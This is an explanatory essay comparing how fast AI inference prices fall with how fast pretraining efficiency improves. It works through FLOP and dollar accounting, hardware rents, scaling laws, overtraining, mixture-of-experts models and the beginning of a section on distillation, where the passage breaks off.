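# Comparing falling AI inference prices with gains in pretraining efficiency

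## Two ways of measuring falling AI costs

The cost of a given level of performance from an artificial intelligence (AI) system falls every year, and researchers measure the decline in two main ways. Some estimate how much computation a developer needs to train a model of fixed quality, and often find that it falls to roughly a third each year. Others track what customers pay to use a model of fixed quality, and find that the price falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. These figures suggest that using AI models has become cheaper far faster than building them has, though part of the difference may come from the units, since the first group counts arithmetic operations and the second counts dollars.

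### Basic terms

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text one token at a time. The newsletter author Dror Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, calls a token a "syllable-sized chunk of text". The predictions depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. A model often has billions of them. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on passages of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. Pretraining does this on a very large body of general text and is usually the longest and most expensive stage. Post-training then adjusts the model using feedback on its answers. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs grow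 with every question users ask.

Two common measures of a model's performance are loss and benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a test passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of 50% and 3.0 for one it gave 5%, so lower is better. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions.

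The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. As Daniel Filan explains in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast episode, this just means a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximations that most later work uses. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, and this backward pass needs about twice the computation of the forward one. Training on D tokens therefore costs

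C ≈ 6ND.

A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so training takes as much computation as about three billion such answers. These estimates leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimates count only those active parameters.

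Customers usually buy inference through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a model and receive its output, and the provider bills them by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, gives a price of $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million tokens of output. The previous model, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50. At the newer prices, a 3,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 6.4 cents. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, billed at the output price, the same answer costs 46.4 cents, although the price per token is unchanged.

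Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1, but it is a different product, so the price cut does not show how fast the price of a fixed level of performance is falling. To measure that, researchers track the quality-adjusted price over time, which is the lowest price at which anyone sells a model that reaches a chosen benchmark score.

### Annual factors and halving times

Both literatures report their results as annual factors. A requirement that falls "3× a year" drops to a third of its level each year, and after t years a requirement with annual factor f stands at 1/fᵗ of where it began. The same rate can also appear as a halving time. Setting the fall equal to 2 and solving for the time in months gives

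T = 12 × ln 2 / ln f,

which for f = 3 is about 7.6 months. In the other direction, f = 2^(12/T). The arithmetic is identical for things that grow: Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, shows the computation that goes into training leading language models growing 5× a year, which it also expresses as a doubling every 5.2 months or as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

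Annual factors multiply, both across years and across causes. A fall of 3× a year comes to 27× over three years, not 9×, and a fall of 50× a year comes to 125,000×. According to the same dashboard, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. If a task also needed 3× less computation each year, and nothing else changed, its cost would fall by 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5× a year.

Factors multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes logarithms the natural scale for comparing them. In the example, ln 3 (1.10) and ln 1.49 (0.40) sum to ln 4.5 (1.50). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) states rates in this form, as "log points per year". The reciprocals of halving times add to give the reciprocal of the combined halving time, so halving times of 7.6 and 20.9 months combine to give one of 5.6 months.

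The choice of scale matters most when the factors are large. The ordinary average of 9× and 900× is about 450×, which is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic midpoint is 90×.

### The two headline rates

For training, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

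Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025) reported that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The median was 50× a year.

| Annual factor | Halving time | Log points per year | Speed relative to 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (training computation) | 7.6 months | 1.10 | 1 |
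| 9× (slowest price trend) | 3.8 months | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| 50× (median price trend) | 2.1 months | 3.91 | 3.6 |
| 900× (fastest price trend) | 1.2 months | 6.80 | 6.2 |

So the slowest price trend is exactly twice as fast as the training trend, with prices falling to a third of their previous level every six months. The fastest is about six times as fast, though dividing 900 by 3 would wrongly suggest a factor of three hundred. The gap is still large, and it is puzzling because many of the same ideas about how to build models should make both training and inference cheaper.

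The training figure is very uncertain. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives a best guess of about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, training would be getting cheaper slightly faster than the slowest of the price trends, which would reverse the gap between them.

### Mismatched units and mismatched samples

The two headline figures differ in at least five respects besides the obvious one, that training and inference are different activities.

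| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI | Can a conversion remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of cost | FLOP | US dollars | Yes, given hardware prices and utilisation |
| Unit of output | A whole training run | A million tokens, rather than a finished task | Yes, given the number of tokens per task |
| Whose cost | Resources used | Seller's price, including any markup | Yes, given the markup |
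| Measure of performance | Loss on test text | Benchmark score | Only in part |
| Period | 2012–2023 | Late 2021 to early 2025 | No |

In OpenAI's 2020 analysis *AI and efficiency*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown examined how much less computation image-recognition models had come to need. They considered using training cost in dollars to measure progress in algorithms, but judged it less well focused because it also reflects improvements in hardware, hardware utilisation (the share of a chip's peak computation that does useful work) and cloud infrastructure. A developer who runs an unchanged training program on cheaper chips, or keeps the same chips busier, pays less without any improvement in the algorithm. Hernandez and Brown also likened comparing computation across years to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of computation accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

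The choice between FLOP and dollars can greatly change the measured gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Moore's Law, which the paper took as a doubling of computation per dollar every two years, would have yielded an 11× gain over the same period. If hardware had kept to that pace, the dollar cost would have fallen about 480×, or 2.4× a year, with the same algorithms.

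OpenAI also reported that ShuffleNet, a later and leaner image classifier, matched AlexNet with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency over five years, or about 1.8× a year. It took this as a sign that training and inference efficiency might improve at similar rates. A single comparison between image classifiers is weak evidence about language models, but the training and inference rates were almost the same here, where both referred to the same level of performance and neither was in dollars.

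Markups and token counts need the same kind of correction as hardware prices. A provider can lower its price by accepting a smaller margin, without changing the computation behind each token. If a model needs ten times as many tokens for an answer, the task costs more even at the same price per token. Anyone who knew the margin and the token count could correct for both, but providers seldom publish their margins. The result would still be somewhat rough, because the cost of inference depends on more than FLOP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists an Inference Performance Index by Jason Li, dated November 2026, that compares inference hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

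Loss and benchmark scores measure something like the same quality, and a model that predicts better tends to score higher, but there is no fixed conversion between them. Post-training can raise a model's score on mathematics or programming problems without any further pretraining, and Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded such improvements. A developer can also prepare a model for a particular benchmark. A price series at a fixed benchmark score therefore includes gains that a pretraining series at a fixed loss is not meant to capture.

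Converting prices to FLOP doesn't correct for differences in the models and years each estimate covers. Ho and colleagues fitted one trend to 231 models, strong and weak, from a decade in which the field changed its basic architecture. Epoch AI used about three years of data and kept only the models that were cheaper than every earlier one at a given score. If efficiency improved faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s, the rate estimated from prices would be higher even with everything in FLOP, and the only remedy would be to estimate both rates again over the same years. Tadepalli pools training and inference estimates that differ in a similar way. The training estimates cover roughly a decade and count FLOP directly, while the inference estimate uses the prices of a small set of models over a short period.

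Two studies of prices can also differ in both unit and sample. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell only 5× to 10× a year, and it gives three reasons for the difference from Epoch AI's results. The first concerns the unit. The study priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens, so its prices reflect the many extra tokens that reasoning models produce. The other two concern the sample. The study had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and its data ran from April 2024 to November 2025, leaving out an early period when, it suggests, prices may have dropped unusually fast. The timing explanation is open to doubt, since the steepest declines in Epoch AI's data began after January 2024.

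## Converting a price into computation

A single accounting identity combines the corrections for hardware prices, utilisation, token counts and markups. It converts computation into a price, or a price into computation.

### The accounting identity

price per task = tokens × FLOP per token ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × dollars per chip-hour × markup

The computation a task needs is the number of tokens multiplied by the FLOP per token (about 2N, where N is the number of active parameters). Dividing this by a chip's actual throughput, which is its rated peak multiplied by its utilisation, gives the chip-hours the task takes. Multiplying the chip-hours by the hourly cost of a chip gives the cost of the task, and adding the markup gives the price.

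Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates one million tokens. That takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in all. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, but at 30% utilisation it does 1.08 × 10¹⁸. The job therefore takes 0.185 chip-hours, or about 11 minutes on one chip, and costs $0.37 before markup at $2 per chip-hour. The table changes one term at a time and also shows whether a pretraining estimate in FLOP would include the change.

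| Term | In the example | Changed to | New price | In a pretraining estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | 10 million | $3.70 | No |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion | $0.19 | Partly |
| Peak FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | $0.19 | No |
| Utilisation | 30% | 10% | $1.11 | No |
| Dollars per chip-hour | $2 | $3 | $0.56 | No |
| Markup | None | 2× | $0.74 | No |

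The entry for active parameters reads "partly" because training computation is about 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a smaller model reaches the same loss on the same data, both training and inference take less computation, but if the same model reaches that loss with less data, only training does.

Estimating computation from a price is much less certain. At 30% utilisation and no markup, a price of $1 per million tokens would cover the cost of running a model with 270 billion active parameters. At 10% utilisation and a markup of 2×, it would cover one with 45 billion. Outsiders seldom know the utilisation or the markup. Annual rates of change are safer to use than levels, because an unknown utilisation or markup cancels out if it stays constant.

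To get annual rates, take logarithms. In log points per year,

fall in price = fall in tokens + fall in FLOP per token + rise in peak FLOP per dollar + rise in utilisation + fall in markup.

Peak FLOP per dollar here combines the chip's speed with its hourly cost. Gundlach and colleagues divide the causes of falling prices similarly, into economic forces, hardware and algorithms.

Two rates can be similar for different reasons. Suppose that over one year a model a quarter of the size comes to match an older one but writes twice as many tokens per task, while utilisation rises from 20% to 30% and peak FLOP per dollar rises 1.3×. These changes contribute 1.39, −0.69, 0.41 and 0.26 log points to the price decline, a total of about 1.4, so the price falls 3.9×. If the amount of training data had not changed, the measured gain in pretraining efficiency would be 4×. The two rates are nearly equal,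 but the reduction in model size is the only change that affects both.

### Memory, batch size and speed

Utilisation, which the identity treats as a known number, depends heavily on how the provider runs the model. Chips that generate text often spend most of their time waiting for data, because they have to read the model's weights from memory before they can do the arithmetic for the next token. Providers handle many users' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all.

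Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a simple model of this process. The time to produce one token for every request in the batch is whichever of these is longer:

reading time = bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2N × batch size ÷ peak FLOP per second

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, has a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second and a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The 100-billion-parameter model from the example takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so reading it once takes 61 milliseconds of chip time. In practice several chips would share the model, since one H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. If the provider serves one request at a time, a million tokens take almost 17 chip-hours and cost $34. In a batch of about 300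 requests, reading and arithmetic take equally long, and the cost falls to $0.11 per million tokens. The example's 30% utilisation corresponds to a batch of roughly 90.

So the same model on the same chip can cost $34 or $0.11, and much of the difference depends on how many customers the provider has. In *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, the engineer Chitral Patil similarly warns that when companies run models on their own hardware, idle chips can make the true cost per token many times higher than expected.

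Even a provider with plenty of customers may not want the cheapest setup, because customers also care about speed. Splitting a model across more chips delivers each answer sooner, but the chips then spend more time communicating. Erdil's full model, which includes these delays, gives a cost for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, of $0.52 per million tokens at 69 tokens per second and $0.70 at 83. Erdil found that observed prices and speeds fitted the model best if a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. A study that records only prices would therefore count a price cut that came from serving the same model more slowly as a gain in efficiency.

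At $0.70, Erdil puts utilisation at about 17%. This seems to be a percentage of the speed a chip can sustain, which Erdil takes to be 70% of the rated peak. The identity uses the rated peak, which would make utilisation about 11%, so a figure borrowed from another source may need converting before it is used there.

Long texts cause a different problem, because a model needs stored intermediate results for all the earlier tokens (the KV cache) to write the next one. The chip has to read this cache separately for each request, so batching doesn't help. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text, it must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token. At $2 per chip-hour, that reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, whereas the identity with 30% utilisation would give $0.46.

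DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, stores a compressed cache about a sixth of the size per token. Erdil estimates that this makes it around six times cheaper than Mistral Large 2 on such texts when speed isn't a priority. But the compression also roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the part of the model that uses the cache, so the design saves a lot of money while using more FLOP. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once, has a similar effect. It adds some arithmetic, but in Erdil's model it doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at a given cost.

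Measurements suggest that arithmetic and memory need separate utilisation figures. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, but only 30% of their rated bandwidth when memory was. Before these corrections, the theoretical model predicts that arithmetic becomes the limit for the closely related Kimi K2.6 at about 870 simultaneous users, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Beyond that point, larger batches no longer lower the cost per token, and a fixed utilisation is a reasonable approximation.

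### Input and cached tokens

Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. A model can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, so it reads its weights once for thousands of them, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. Erdil expects utilisation of 50% or more on input, about three times the figure for output, and concludes that input tokens should cost about a third as much. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o roughly matched that ratio. Across practical speeds, Erdil estimates that output tokens cost three to five times as much as input tokens. Anthropic charges $8 for input and $40 for output on Fable 5.2, which is at the top of that range.

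In the 100-billion-parameter example, a million input tokens cost $0.22 at 50% utilisation, and a million output tokens cost $0.65 at 17%. A request with eight input tokens for every output token would average $0.27 per million. A task that needs a long answer to a short question could average more than twice as much per token with the same model, chip and markup.

Cached input is cheaper still. When a request begins with text the model has already processed, the provider can reuse the KV cache and skip most of the arithmetic. This matters most for AI agents, which may call a model dozens of times during one job and send the accumulated history each time. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes such reuse as extremely high for agents, and notes that benchmarks with fixed-length, single-turn requests omit it. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of input tokens were billed at the lower cached rate when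 it estimated how many tokens software engineers could buy with a daily budget. A more careful version of the identity would therefore add up separate costs for new input, cached input and output, each with its own utilisation. The FLOP count for cached tokens would be close to zero.

### Numerical precision

A FLOP count also doesn't reflect how precise each operation is. Computers can store a model's weights in 16 bits each, or round them to 8 or 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and many chips process them faster. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit ones. Rounding a model from 16 to 8 bits leaves its FLOP per token unchanged, but can halve the price.

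Erdil's model gives a cost of $0.70 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit weights and $0.23 with 4-bit weights. The cheaper versions are also faster. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights is a threefold saving with no reduction in FLOP, as long as rounding the weights does not noticeably lower the quality of the answers.

Whether the gain from lower-precision arithmetic counts as progress in hardware or in algorithms depends partly on how chip speed is measured. If peak speed means the speed in the fastest format a chip offers, each new low-precision format counts as better hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every chip in 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the faster formats that AI companies actually use. A third measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 then scores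 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and the gain from rounding is credited to the algorithms that let the model work with shorter numbers. The choice of measure can matter a lot, since according to Epoch AI the raw speed of AI chips has risen only about 20% a year, with further gains from lower-precision formats and from circuits specialised for AI.

### How fast hardware gets cheaper

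Most published estimates have hardware price-performance improving by 1.3× to 1.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the FLOP per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, a rate of 1.39× a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) found a rate of 1.3× for leading data-centre chips. For the 1.3× estimate, Epoch AI calculated the price of a chip by dividing the inflation-adjusted cost of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, so the price includes a share of the server and its internal connections.

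Epoch AI's current figure of 1.49× a year (90% confidence interval: 1.36× to 1.66×) comes from a different method. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold, in bit-operations per second, by what buyers paid for them. The prices cover only the chip or its module. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, the prices are closer to production cost than to a market price, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

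Growth was very uneven around this average. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But the long-run rate is similar to the average. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also about 1.49× a year.

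At these rates, hardware would account for at most about a tenth of the median fall in API prices. The rates are between 0.26 and 0.40 log points a year, while the median price trend of 50× a year is 3.91 log points.

However, peak arithmetic may understate what newer chips contribute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. The capacity figure draws on the Inference Performance Index, which covers more than arithmetic. By that measure, each unit of peak computation could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Someone using the identity with peak FLOP would count that improvement as higher utilisation.

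### Purchase prices and rents

The identity requires a cost per hour, which for many companies is the rent they pay for their chips. That rent covers far more than the chip. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Spread over five years of continuous use, $26,000 is about $0.59 an hour, but a one-year contract for the same chip cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025. The rest of the rent has to cover servers, networking, electricity, buildings, idle time and the owner's profit.

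The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that GPU rents also follow supply and demand. The contract figures cover the middle half of the prices the firm found. The composite index combines several kinds of rental and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies.

| Period | H100, one-year contract, per hour | H100, composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
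| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the contract rent for the same chip fell by a little over 40% and the composite index by 57%. Contract rents then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The report attributes the rise to demand from coding agents and open-weight models, and to a shortage of memory chips. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new data-centre capacity. The composite index barely moved over the same months. Advertised on-demand prices are a poor guide in a shortage because providers tend to leave them unchanged until the chips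 sell out, as these chips had by February.

Prices for the rest of 2026 come from several trackers that measure different things. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites the trading platform Ornn, where an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) lists Amazon's on-demand price at $6.88. At these October prices, the million tokens in the example would cost from $0.51 to $1.27 before markup. The shortage may since have eased. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

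Hardware progress can also look different when measured by rents instead of purchase prices. Epoch AI rates the GB200 at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar of purchase price. The GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per second as the H100. The B200, a closely related but slightly slower chip, rented on Ornn for $6.75 in September, or 2.1 times the H100's rent, so renting a B200 gave at most about 1.2 times the H100's performance per dollar.

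For a provider that rents its chips, contract rents are probably the best figure to use, since most rentals are under contracts of six months or longer. They can considerably change how we interpret an API price. If a provider signed new one-year contracts for H100s in March 2026 and charged the same per task as in October 2025, it must have either cut the chip-hours per task by 28% to offset the higher rent or accepted a smaller markup.

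## How savings in training carry over to inference

Even when training and inference are both measured in FLOP, a saving in one need not bring an equal saving in the other, because only training computation depends on the amount of training data. Customers benefit from a training gain to the extent that it lets developers build smaller models.

### Parameter efficiency and data efficiency

Most work on this question starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022. It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they trained with it. With two efficiency terms added, it reads

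L = E + A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Parameter efficiency, p, measures how much each parameter contributes, and data efficiency, q, measures how much each token does. Both equal 1 in the starting year. If p rises to 2, a model with half as many parameters reaches the same loss on the same data.

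Now write N′ = pN and D′ = qD for the effective model size and effective data. The loss depends only on N′ and D′, and the training cost becomes

6ND = 6N′D′ ÷ (pq).

A change in p or q therefore rescales the training computation for every combination of N′ and D′ by the same factor, so the combination that reaches a given loss with the least computation stays the same. Training with that combination, called compute-optimal training, now takes a model p times smaller, q times less data and p × q times less computation. The FLOP per token at inference, about 2N, fall only by a factor of p.

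So a 4× saving in training can have quite different effects on inference:

| Source of the gain | p | q | Training saving | Inference saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in parameters | 4 | 1 | 4× | 4× |
| Split evenly | 2 | 2 | 4× | 2× |
| All in data | 1 | 4 | 4× | 1× (none) |

### The historical split

Ho and colleagues fitted a version of this equation in which p and q grow at constant rates. Their preferred version, which leaves out E, implies that parameter efficiency grew only 1.06× a year and data efficiency 2.5×. Taken literally, these rates mean that three years of progress would cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 18, but the FLOP per token by a factor of only 1.2.

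However, the split is very poorly estimated. Neither growth rate is statistically significant on its own. When the researchers refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, a high estimate for one rate tended to come with a low estimate for the other, and only the combined rate was reasonably stable. This is probably because language models grew in size and in training data over the same years, so few cases could separate the two effects. The split also varies a lot between versions of the analysis. The table gives annual factors calculated from the central estimates.

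| Version of the model | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.06× | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| With the constant E included | 1.12× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Allowing for similarity between models from the same paper | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| Counting repeated passes over the same data | 0.6× | 23× | 14× |

In the third version, the gain is split almost evenly. In the last, parameters become less efficient every year, which is hard to believe. The first three versions have nearly the same training rate, but they imply inference efficiency gains ranging from 6% to 40% a year.

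There is some independent reason to think data matters more. Ho and colleagues could not separate better use of data from better data, so careful filtering of training text counts towards q. An Epoch AI essay on software progress argues that better data, including text written by other models, accounts for most of the recent gains. If so, a large part of the training gain would not make inference cheaper unless developers deliberately used it to train smaller models.

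### Overtraining

They can do this because many combinations of model size and training data reach the same loss. Choosing a different combination changes the cost of inference even if p and q stay fixed.

Early large models had too many parameters and too little training data for the computation they used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 1.7 training tokens for each. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens should match GPT-3's loss. It would need about a third of the training computation and a twelfth of the computation per token at inference. These figures are rough because the published constants were rounded in a way that biases predictions. But whenever a developer replaces a large model with a smaller one trained on more data, the inference saving must exceed the training saving, because the extra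 data adds computation only in training.

Past the optimum, training gets more expensive while inference continues to get cheaper. This is overtraining, and it pays if enough people use the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, chose N and D to minimise the total computation over a model's lifetime,

6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use),

for a fixed loss. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10¹³ tokens. The best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total computation by 28%. Training takes 29% more computation than before, and each token in use takes 2.2 times less. In a study of training efficiency this model would look like a step backwards, while in a study of prices it would look like a large improvement.

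Overtraining also lets developers pass a pure data gain on to customers. Suppose q rises to 4 and p stays at 1. A developer who takes the full 4× training saving gets no inference saving. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a developer who trains on the same amount of data as before can make the model 2.6 times smaller, which saves 2.6× on both training and inference. One who uses the same training compute as before can make it 4.6 times smaller. The exponents that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs give 2.9 and 6.7 instead.

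Training on more data can shrink a model only so far. As D grows, the data term approaches zero, and the size term can grow only until it accounts for all of the permitted extra loss. With the published exponents, even unlimited data would make the model only about 10 times smaller than the compute-optimal one. With Sardana and colleagues' exponents, the limit is about 22 times. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a similar rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who estimated that each technique of this kind can reduce training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Spread over three years, a one-off factor of ten amounts to about 2.2× a year, which is a substantial contribution to falling prices but far less than the median price trend of 50× a year.

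Sardana and colleagues tested whether real models follow the formula so far from the optimum by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the highest ratios, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra data would help.

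The best amount of overtraining also depends on whether developers are minimising FLOP or dollars. Sardana and colleagues considered a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and handles 2 trillion tokens in use. They found that ignoring inference wastes only 1.3% of total FLOP but 36% of the dollar cost, because they assumed that chips run at 50% utilisation in training and 1% when generating text. Erdil's estimates of utilisation for output are much higher than 1%, so the dollar figure is probably too high for a provider with large batches. Still, developers have more reason to overtrain if they are minimising dollars.

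Developers now train models on more data relative to their size than they did in 2022. Epoch AI's data show that Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter in 2022, and Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, on 214 two years later. Across open-weight models, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

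The case for small models is even stronger when users can sample many answers to each question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave models equal budgets for training and for inference, so a smaller model could make more attempts. They tested the models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. A 37-million-parameter model trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter succeeded on 49.9% of passages with about 27 attempts at each, while a compute-optimal model with 455 million parameters succeeded on 27.3% with about two. A model succeeded on a passage if any of its answers was right, a measure that is useful only where someone can easily check the answers. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result extends to commercial systems.

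### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have also raised the ratio of data to active parameters, for reasons that have little to do with overtraining. These models divide many of their parameters into groups, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few experts, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. By Epoch AI's figures, it was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio, but 400 per active parameter, or 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

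The efficiency gain from switching to mixture-of-experts often carries over to inference only in part, because the chips still have to store all the experts and read whichever ones the tokens in a batch need. By the argument above, it should carry over in full if N in the scaling law means active parameters, as it does in the FLOP estimates, because the switch is then mainly a gain in p.

Epoch AI's analysis of inference with mixture-of-experts models uses GPT-4 as an example, with unofficial figures of 1.8 trillion total parameters and 275 billion active ones. When the model processes a prompt, or generates text slowly in large batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the model costs about as much to run as a dense one with 275 billion parameters. When it must generate text quickly, batches are smaller, and reading weights and moving data between chips take most of the time. It then costs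 about as much as a dense model with 950 billion parameters, or 3.5 times what the FLOP count implies. As a rough rule for fast generation, a model that activates an eighth of its parameters costs as much as a dense model half its total size.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, describe a "double penalty" for mixture-of-experts models at inference. Routing splits each batch among the experts, so each reading of an expert's weights serves fewer tokens. If each expert handles an eighth of the tokens, a batch of 300 requests gives it only about 38 at a time, far below the roughly 300 at which an H100 spends equal time on arithmetic and reading memory. The experts also fill memory that could otherwise hold the KV cache, which matters most for long texts. They conclude that these models often lose their training advantage at inference.

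The gain in p also depends on the task. The Kempner Institute's *Mixture of Parrots* reports that adding experts helps a model recall facts about as much as enlarging a dense network does, but helps much less with reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore match a large dense model on a knowledge benchmark but fall behind it on a mathematics one, so no single conversion from active parameters to an equivalent dense model will be right for both.

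### Distillation

Developers can also improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model (the student) may learn from text the larger model (the teacher) generated, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the computation into three parts. With the usual approximations, the total is

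6 × student size × student tokens + 2 × teacher size × student tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens.

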